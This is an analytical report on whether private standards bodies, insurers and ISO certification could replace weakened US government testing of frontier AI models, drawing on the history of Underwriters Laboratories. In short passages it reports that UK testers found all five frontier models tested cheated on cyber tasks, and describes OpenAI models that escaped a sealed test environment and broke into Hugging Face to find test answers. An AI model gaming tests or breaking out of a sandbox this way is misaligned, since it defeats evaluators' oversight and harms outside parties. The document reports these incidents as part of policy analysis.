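# Private Standards Bodies as Substitutes for Government AI Testing

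## What government AI testing did and how it weakened

Private standards bodies are organisations outside government that write technical rules and test products or firms against them. In the United States such bodies test electrical goods, and one polices stockbrokers. Since 2025 AI companies, legislators and researchers have proposed that similar bodies help check frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some of these models can find security holes in software that banks and hospitals rely on, and the models' developers know far more about them than outsiders do.

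The United States also has a government tester, a small centre in the Commerce Department that examines AI models before their release. It still tests models, but between early 2025 and the end of 2026 it lost several directors, most of its freedom to publish and much of its independence from the White House, and the National Security Agency (NSA) took on part of its job. The functions a private body would have to replace depend on which of these losses matters most.

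### From a test to a decision

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, if a bank wants to know whether a model could help an intruder, a tester might put the model in a closed computer network, give it fifty hacking tasks and count how many it completes. A tester who chose harder tasks or allowed more attempts would get a different number. A standard is a document that specifies the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and perhaps the passing score. Certification is a written statement by a body that the model, or the company behind it, meets the standard. A certificate is only as reliable as the certifier, so another body may check that the certifier is competent and impartial, which is called accreditation.

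None of this obliges anyone to act. Someone else makes that decision, such as a regulator who can block a release, a bank that refuses to buy an uncertified model, or the developer's own managers.

The US centre has worked almost entirely at the beginning of this sequence, evaluating models and helping industry draft voluntary standards. According to Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it does not certify models, and nobody in the federal government or the AI firms is legally required to listen to it.

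### The centre at its best

The Biden administration created the centre in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, the centre reached its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. These gave its staff access to major new models before and after public release. The centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

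NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that had never been released to the public. Developers frequently provided versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This probably matters more than the number of evaluations, because a public model refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who has only that version learns more about the refusals than about the model's underlying abilities. With the safeguards removed, the tester can measure what the model would do for someone who had bypassed them. Specialists from other agencies took part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group convened by the centre, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified settings.

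NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is an example of the centre's published work. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026, and the centre finished its assessment on July 8. The centre rated the model's overall capabilities level with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability level with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By that measure, the Chinese model was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. The comparison uses a scale on which a 400-point increase means a tenfold rise in the odds of solving a task. If a model had an even chance of solving a task, one rated 400 points higher would solve it about ten times in eleven.

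The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on American reference models did. However, the model seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's rules) better than other Chinese open-weight models. The centre added that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. The full assessment describes the methods in appendices, so outsiders can dispute the result.

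The centre produced less public work on standards than on evaluations. Its standards work included guidelines, help for industry with voluntary standards, and a request for public comment on the secure use of AI agents, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentions alongside the evaluations.

Even in this good period, the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

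### Less capacity

The first setback came in February 2025. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described press reports that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts would target probationary staff, which included most of the AI Safety Institute's employees. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier. Because the figure of 500 was a reported plan, it is weak evidence of how many people the institute actually lost. The institute survived, and later that year the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

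The centre then went through directors quickly. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, which Transformer links partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall, a science official from the first Trump administration, took over and resigned after about three months, Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on July 20. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

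Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. The Associated Press put this at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026 by including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, and put the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its role into law.

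The centre was small from the start, but it kept good people. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models, and many in Washington rate its technical staff among the strongest in the government. A lack of money and stable leadership limited how much it could test, but doesn't explain why its findings had so little influence.

### Executive Order 14409 and a narrower scope

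The centre's remit had already changed. The Congressional Research Service says federal policy has shifted from AI safety, which includes whether a model's behaviour fits human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. NIST now directs the centre to lead unclassified evaluations and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to its current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

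Then came Mythos, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that can find security flaws in software. It was part of the reason for Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a new federal process that works roughly as follows:

- The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
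- The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give it access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

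All of this is voluntary for the developer, and the order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. NIST has only a consulting role, which was added late. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that the signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted. An earlier draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14.

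The government put the NSA in charge because the agency knows more about offensive hacking than any civilian office and some tests need classified information. A public benchmark for cyberattack skills would also show adversaries what the government looks for. But the new process measures only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its own developer, would not become a covered frontier model for that reason. The centre could still test for the biological risk under its own mandate, but it has no comparable process for doing so.

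The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director has authority over both the threshold and the finding that a particular model crosses it, and that nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, since they hold security clearances and take no money from AI developers. The Congressional Research Service is more concerned that developers may decline to take part or that the time allowed may be too short. Staffing is also a concern, since CISA had lost a third of its workforce and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

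A White House official told reporters in early August that the agencies had met their deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the result as voluntary assessments of offensive cyber capability. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the framework, the metrics or a starting date. A bank or a rival laboratory therefore had no way to learn what a model must do to reach the tests' threshold.

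Meanwhile the government had shown that it could stop a model with little reliance on its own tests. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access by foreign nationals to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version. It lifted the controls about two weeks later. The centre seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on what followed. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and that the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff played a large part in the dispute, while the centre's director held technical meetings.

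### The halt on publication

Before the order, there were already signs that the government was publicizing its testing less. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that on May 11, less than a week after the three new testing agreements, the Commerce Department's announcement of them was no longer on its website. The department gave no explanation.

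On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order. The centre was to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's account, reports that the pause came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

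That concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out, and which prompts produce them, would help an attacker. It is a weaker argument against publishing a summary, because the GLM-5.2 assessment shows that the centre can state how capable a model is at hacking without explaining how to carry out the attacks.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made much the same case in a letter of June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted the security worries and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help the researchers and benchmarking organisations outside government that also test models. If he is right, the halt deprived the organisations that might replace government testing of findings that help them.

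The halt was only partial, since the GLM-5.2 assessment came out on July 17, more than five weeks after the Journal's story. But in August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having ceased to publish its research. It's hard to say how much the public lost. The two earlier reports that Budd cited, from September 2025 and May 2026, were also about Chinese models, made by DeepSeek, and publication about American models had always depended on goodwill.

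### Less independence

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Because the order applied across the whole government, the new name alone is little evidence about testing.

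The changes in who runs the centre matter more. On October 12 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

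People in and around the White House had settled the response to Mythos with the centre only marginally involved. The arrangement puts testers closer to those people, who might then at least listen to them. Some observers also expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Critics, however, fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions.

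The Associated Press reported this as a fear and described no case of a changed finding. But with so few public reports, outsiders would have trouble noticing one. Secrecy also makes political control harder to resist, because a tester under pressure can point to published results and methods, and the centre now has few recent ones.

### What grew, and who else tests

Some parts of federal testing expanded over the same period. The number of developers with announced agreements rose from two to five, and the NSA gained a formal role in judging frontier models. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to it. Government officials may well know more about frontier models than they did in 2024, but people outside government have less information to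 judge them by.

British test results are still public. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and that all five cheated. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from the US centre, according to Transformer. The institute has no direct regulatory powers, but the European Union does. Its AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers.

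US federal policy was still changing in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. In September, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without explaining how anyone would monitor it. His Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body, has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

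## How Underwriters Laboratories made private testing count

The best-known private tester in the United States is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on toasters, cables and fire extinguishers. More than 22 billion products a year carry it, according to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*. UL has never been able to stop a company from selling an untested product. Manufacturers submit to its tests because others, at first mainly insurers, make it harder for them to do business if they don't.

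### Insurers with a fire problem

In 1892 the insurers due to cover the Chicago World's Fair against fire considered backing out. Builders were running miles of untried electrical wiring next to walls of jute and plaster, and the insurers remembered the fire that had destroyed much of Chicago in 1871. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, the insurers brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect the wiring. They insured the fair partly because of his inspections.

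Merrill had already urged his employer, a Boston insurers' association, to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the association refused. After the fair he found backers among the fire insurers and some equipment manufacturers. In 1894 he opened a laboratory on the third floor of a fire patrol station, in a room that doubled as a hayloft. His first report was on an asbestos paper that its maker described as fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill agreed that it was fireproof but rejected the claim that it was non-absorbent. In 1895 he and a small team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

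The insurers had two financial reasons to pay for this. The Institute for Law & AI explains that an insurer that reduces risk can win customers by charging lower premiums. It adds that once the insurer has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. Car insurers acted on the same incentives in 1959, when they funded an institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design.

Insurers funded UL until 1917, when it separated financially from the National Board of Fire Underwriters, their national association, which was worried about lawsuits over UL's findings. Manufacturers' fees replaced the insurers' contributions, and a manufacturer had to pay whether or not its product passed. Roughly half of products passed at about that time.

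### A toaster's route to the mark

Before a company can sell a new toaster with a UL mark, UL needs a written standard for it. By 1987 UL had 534 safety standards, which it wrote with input from manufacturers, retailers, insurers, consumers and government officials. The standard for toasters might limit how hot the casing gets and how much current can leak into it, but it would not cover the quality of the toast. The Chicago Tribune wrote in 1971 that UL cared less about which of two toasters made better toast than about whether both were free of fire and injury hazards.

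The company sends UL a description of the toaster and as many samples as UL asks for. Engineers test the samples, sometimes until the toasters fail. In 1916 the work took a month on average and up to six months for difficult products. If the toaster passes, UL adds it to a published directory of certified products, which is what "UL Listed" refers to. After an inspector compares the first production run with the tested toaster, the company can ship toasters with the mark.

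A company could submit a good toaster for testing and later save money by using thinner wire, so UL makes factory inspections a condition of the mark. Its field engineers normally arrive unannounced (UL Solutions, 2023). They must pick samples at random from goods that carry the mark or are about to carry it (UL, 2023). They also check the company's records and test instruments. In 1977 UL made 254,000 factory inspections and issued 2 billion marks.

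An inspector who finds a discrepancy writes a "variation notice", and the company has to correct the fault. If it doesn't, UL can make it remove the mark from the affected toasters or withdraw the certification. The company could often still sell the toasters legally, but it would have more trouble finding buyers.

### Who made the mark matter

Insurers applied the first pressure, from the 1890s. UL sent favourable results to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins, and underwriters used the label to judge a building's risk. A factory owner with unlisted wiring or sprinklers could expect tougher questions about insurance cover.

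Merrill saw after Chicago's Iroquois Theatre fire of 1903 how easily companies could sell worthless fire-protection equipment. The label began to help with sales after 1906, when UL started marking individual products. Shops and their customers could then look for a mark without reading a test report. UL issued 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month in 1923.

Local government also got involved early. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. The association writes model fire and electrical codes and incorporated UL's test results into them. Under a 1914 agreement between the association, the insurers' national board and UL, UL alone judged whether a device was technically suitable. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that model codes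 have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. These governments almost always do, and insurers take account of how strictly each community enforces its code. Once a code is law, a city electrical inspector may refuse to approve unlisted equipment in a new building. The government is then enforcing a code that private bodies wrote, based on tests that private bodies ran.

Liability became more important from the 1960s, when American courts made it much easier to sue the maker or seller of a defective product. A company with no evidence of testing is in a worse position in such a case, although a UL mark alone isn't enough to win it.

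Federal law came last. In 1971 a manufacturer could sell a kitchen range without passing any federal electrical test. The next year Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Act, which led to a federal commission that could set mandatory standards. UL's president, Baron Whitaker, told Congress that the greatest gain would come from the act's mere existence, because it would make industry "want to do it themselves". If he was right, the act helped private testing mainly through the threat of federal rules.

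The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which Congress created in 1970 to oversee workplaces, went further by naming UL in its rules. They accepted electrical equipment approved by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" (NRTL), "such as, but not limited to" UL and Factory Mutual. This put smaller rivals at a disadvantage. In Compliance Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* recounts that one of them, MET, had to prove that it was "such as" UL. OSHA had published a procedure for recognising laboratories in 1973 but never implemented it. OSHA's *Safety Testing* (1988) deleted the two names from 23 provisions and set up a new procedure, now known as the NRTL programme, under which any laboratory could apply. UL received temporary recognition for five years and then had to apply for renewal, according to OSHA (1995).

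The NRTL programme is a government-run form of accreditation. UL had operated for more than 75 years before OSHA's rules named it, and for 94 before the agency had a working procedure for judging laboratories. Private pressure clearly came first, but local codes gave UL's findings legal force long before federal law did, so calling UL a purely voluntary success would be misleading.

### Failures and complaints

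Much of this history comes from UL, so its authorised account's praise for the label's "incorruptible credibility" deserves little weight. The failure rate of about half is better evidence that the early tests were demanding, since UL was failing customers who paid its fees.

UL's most serious known mistake involved asbestos, the material in Merrill's first report. UL and other fire-prevention experts helped to make it popular in houses and schools. Asbestos did resist fire, and according to UL's history it saved many lives, but its fibres can kill people who inhale them. UL tested for fire, the hazard its backers worried about, and those tests could not reveal the danger of inhaling the fibres.

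In the 1970s, the new Consumer Product Safety Commission asked UL to develop a mandatory safety standard for television sets, which could catch fire or give electric shocks. After its employees spent 7,000 hours on the work, UL concluded that no mandatory standard was necessary. It found the sets reasonably safe, so it may have been right. But UL earned its income from voluntary certification, which federal rules could have replaced, so it had a financial interest in that conclusion.

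From 1977, UL ran programmes to give manufacturers the faster service they wanted. After 1988, manufacturers could also use other laboratories more easily. Intertek, which competes with UL, counts 19 recognised laboratories in *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020). Competition probably lowers fees and shortens queues. It also allows manufacturers to seek out the least demanding tester, and OSHA's checks on the laboratories are the main protection against this.

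UL moved its testing business into a for-profit company, UL Solutions, in 2012. UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024, according to its *Executive Leadership*. Besides serving customers who expect certificates, it now has shareholders who expect growth. UL says that its prices are fair and also fund investment in safety science, and that its non-profit affiliate does independent research. The non-profit side still controls the company. It is probably too early to tell whether the listing has affected how strictly UL Solutions tests.

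### How far the comparison with AI holds

A toaster stays as UL tested it unless the factory changes something. An AI model is more stable in one respect, since copies of a model file are identical and a tester can confirm this with a quick calculation. But developers often replace their models, and they change the instructions, tools and safeguards around a model while keeping its name. A test that took a month, as UL's did in 1916, could take up much of the time in which its result was relevant. Unannounced inspection would also be harder, because the inspector would need access to the developer's servers and could not just take a box from the production line.

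The hazards of AI are also less certain than those of electricity were. In 1893 engineers knew what an electrical fire was and could reproduce one on a bench. AI testers are still working out which dangers to look for, and the UK's AI Security Institute has found that some models cheat on the tests. Testing can even harm outsiders. CSIS describes an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability inside a sealed environment, with the models' safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to the test.

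UL could also learn from accidents. Its early newsletters printed reports of fires and electrocutions, and Whitaker told Congress that manufacturers resisted safety improvements unless accident records implicated the design. AI has few comparable records, and the losses so far vary widely. A false statement by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to a copyright settlement of $1.5 billion. Merrill's insurers had little data on electrified buildings either, but fires happened often enough for evidence to build up within a few years. The AI harms that worry governments most, such as help with a biological weapon, are rare or have not happened yet, and waiting for data on them would be dangerous.

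AI losses might also arrive all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies and each has a 1% chance of a large loss in any year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If all the companies use the same model and the losses come from a defect in it, the insurer might see no claims for decades and then 10,000 in a single year. The long-run average is the same, but 10,000 claims in one year could bankrupt the insurer.

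UL also had enough customers that it could lose any one of them. By the early 1920s, its inspectors were visiting thousands of factories. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, and a private tester that offends one of them could lose a large share of its work. Having few developers makes inspection more manageable, but it still seems like a net disadvantage for a private tester, which needs to be able to say no to its customers.

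### What insurers and certifiers have done about AI

Insurers have responded to AI mainly by securing the right not to cover it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made templates available for excluding generative AI. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant might lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers' preparations in July. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability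 policies and most policyholders had not checked theirs.

These filings don't show how much cover has disappeared. AIG, for example, obtained the option to exclude AI but has said it has no current plans to use it. Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argue that the worries are exaggerated, because existing policies pay some AI claims and a specialist market will probably develop.

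An exclusion also gives a company no safety standard to meet. UL's early backers more usefully tied their judgement of a risk to a test, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to do the same for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). To buy cover of up to $50 million, a customer must be certified against AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, and undergo outside evaluations every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. Because AIUC both writes the standard and sells the insurance, it could lose money on claims if the standard is too lax and lose customers if it is too strict.

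Other insurers are experimenting with AI cover too. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold policies that pay out when a model's performance falls below an agreed level, such as a target accuracy. Armilla offers cover of up to $25 million for AI errors and underperformance.

CSIS wants such arrangements to grow, with government-licensed verifiers checking AI systems for insurers. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed this licensing idea, sponsored CSIS's research. CSIS acknowledges that the history of cyber insurance is a reason for caution. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover and had enforced their security requirements inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, they may also have helped finance the criminals. These insurers had the same incentive to reduce losses as Merrill's backers, but they never found good ways to inspect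 their customers' systems.

UL Solutions has also entered the field. On October 31, 2025, it published UL 3115, a set of certification requirements for AI-based products. UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation", which UL uses where it has no full standard. It applies to products such as fault detectors in machinery, heating controls and customer-service applications that use a language model, according to UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*. In March 2026, Qcells and Omniconn became the first companies to receive the certification (Brady, 2026).

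UL assesses AI very differently from a toaster. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said in May that UL was doing the work "entirely through document review". Customers send in documents that show how they built their systems. Slone also spoke of testing how a system responds under different conditions, which seems to contradict this unless he meant reviewing the customers' own tests. He said a certificate applies only to one version of a product, for one use, at one point in time.

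### Where frontier models fit in

Very little of this applies directly to frontier models. UL 3115 and AIUC-1 cover products and agents, which companies often build on somebody else's model. An auditor might establish that a customer-service agent protects personal data without learning whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid. The government's testers have tried to answer that second kind of question, but UL mentions no such tests in the description of its service.

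Frontier developers buy insurance, but the amounts are small compared with their possible losses. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount, and its insurance did not pay for all of it. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses larger than insurers could cover.

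Developers have other ways to handle the risk. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a "captive", a subsidiary that insures its own parent, which would have much less reason than an outside insurer to demand an independent test. Developers also pass losses on to customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for some intellectual property claims.

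An insurer that wanted to set tougher conditions would struggle to judge the models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models, because developers restrict access to some of them and the public benchmarks have become too easy. This left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". The US centre halted publication the same month, which removed another possible source of information.

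Governments could supply some of the missing pressure by requiring AI companies to carry insurance. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed this, on the model of nuclear power. In July 2026 a report by AIUC, several insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI outlined a scheme with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, with the federal government as a backstop for both. A developer would then need to satisfy an insurer, but the insurer would still need a standard to test against. CSIS finds no widely accepted method for assessing a deployed AI system's risk in terms an insurer can price.

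## Writing the tests: ISO and the limits of AI measurement

An insurer or regulator that wants a shared test would normally look to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies based in Geneva. ISO's standards cover everything from screw threads to quality management, and it writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

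ISO does not test or certify, and it doesn't allow anyone to use its logo in connection with certification. After it publishes a standard, independent and largely private certification bodies check companies against it, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. Accreditation bodies can check the certifiers, but a certifier may operate without accreditation. A company that advertises itself as "ISO certified" therefore has a certificate from another organisation, and the certificate's value depends partly on which organisation issued it.

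### How an ISO standard is made

ISO's members are national bodies, one per country, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A national body can join a committee as a participating member, which votes on drafts as they develop, or as an observing member, which ISO allows to comment. The 2026 directives of ISO/IEC (2026) set out the following stages:

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
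|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five must supply experts. | 12 weeks by default |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft. | No fixed period |
| Committee | National bodies comment, and the group revises the draft until the committee's chair finds consensus. | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
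| Enquiry | All national bodies vote. | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text. | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO corrects errors and publishes the standard. | Up to 6 weeks |

A draft passes an enquiry or approval vote if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. For example, if 40 countries vote and 30 of them are participating members, the draft needs at least 20 of those 30 votes, and it fails if 11 or more of the 40 countries vote no. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons don't count.

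The default ballots and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting time for writing. Committees can skip some steps. Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of training slides, puts the shortest route at about nine months and the default route at up to 36 months. ISO cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although the committee can get one extension of up to a year.

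Companies have no vote, but their employees can help write the text. ISO says they act in the working group as independent experts, not as national delegates. The organisations that lend experts or manage projects pay for most of ISO's standards work, including travel and working time. ISO estimates that its secretariat, which is funded by members' dues and sales of standards, accounts for only about a fifth of the cost. ANSI's *Guide for U.S. Delegates to ISO and IEC Meetings* assumes that a delegate's employer has agreed to pay.

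A frontier developer can spare several engineers for three years much more easily than a university laboratory or a consumer group can. Nonprofit organisations can take part as "liaisons", but they can't vote. This gives established companies an opportunity to steer standards to their own advantage. However, no company can veto a standard, even through sustained opposition, although ISO's consensus rules require the committee to take objections seriously.

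ISO also has a faster route, which might suit AI better. When the market urgently needs a document, a committee can publish a "publicly available specification" if a simple majority approves it in an eight-week ballot. It can also adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. An AI industry group could therefore write and publish a test, offer it to ISO and possibly get a decision within months. Such a specification lasts at most six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

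### Certifying a developer and accrediting a laboratory

The best-known ISO standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records an organisation uses to govern its AI work. Certification follows the pattern of ISO 9001, the older quality management standard. ANSI (2010) explains that an ISO 9001 certifier audits an organisation's management system.

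If a developer's rules require a risk assessment before every release, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask to see the rule, the assessment for a recent model and evidence that the right manager approved it. The auditor wouldn't try to get the model to design a pathogen, and the standard sets no limit on how much help the model may give with such a task. The developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so in principle a cautious developer and a fairly reckless one could both get certificates if each followed its own procedures.

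Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, 15 months before its Mythos model appeared. The certificate gave a bank some reason to think that Anthropic managed its AI work in an orderly way, but no information about whether Mythos could break into the bank's systems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) classes the standard among tools that organisations mainly use internally to govern their AI.

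ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence of laboratories. To be accredited under it, a laboratory must show that it is impartial, that its staff are competent and that its methods work for their intended purpose. It must also evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements and state in its reports that the results relate only to the items it tested. Accreditation covers particular kinds of test, so a laboratory's accreditation for measuring lead in drinking water does not extend to testing AI models.

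A buyer would learn more about what a model can do from an accredited laboratory than from a certified developer. But accreditation is only useful once a sound testing method exists. A laboratory could reliably count how many of fifty hacking tasks a model completes, and the count might still be a poor guide to what the model could do inside a hospital's network.

### What certified firms did differently

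ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good evidence on its effects, but researchers have studied ISO 9001 and its environmental counterpart, ISO 14001, for decades. Both are also used to certify management systems. Critics have long complained that ISO 14001 doesn't limit how much a factory may pollute, and one could make a similar complaint about ISO/IEC 42001.

Some certified firms did perform better. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies to compare those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived increased their sales, employment and average pay faster than the surviving non-adopters. The adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Matching can't completely rule out that better-run companies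 were more likely to seek certification, and the study measured business success and working conditions, not product safety.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) examined about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government pollution rules. The study adjusted statistically for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join. This is probably the most encouraging result for AI, because it concerns harm to outsiders.

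A smaller study, Philippe Barla's *ISO 14001 Certification and Environmental Performance in Quebec's Pulp and Paper Industry* (2007), was less favourable. It used monthly data from 37 plants between 1997 and 2003 and found that certification did not reduce their discharges of suspended solids or process water. The effects of certification differed greatly from plant to plant.

*Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Olivier Boiral, 2007) examines nine certified industrial organisations in Canada. Boiral found a good deal of ceremonial behaviour, in which organisations appeared to conform for auditors while their daily practice was only loosely connected to the documents. The cases show how a firm can pass an audit without changing much, though nine are too few to show how common this is.

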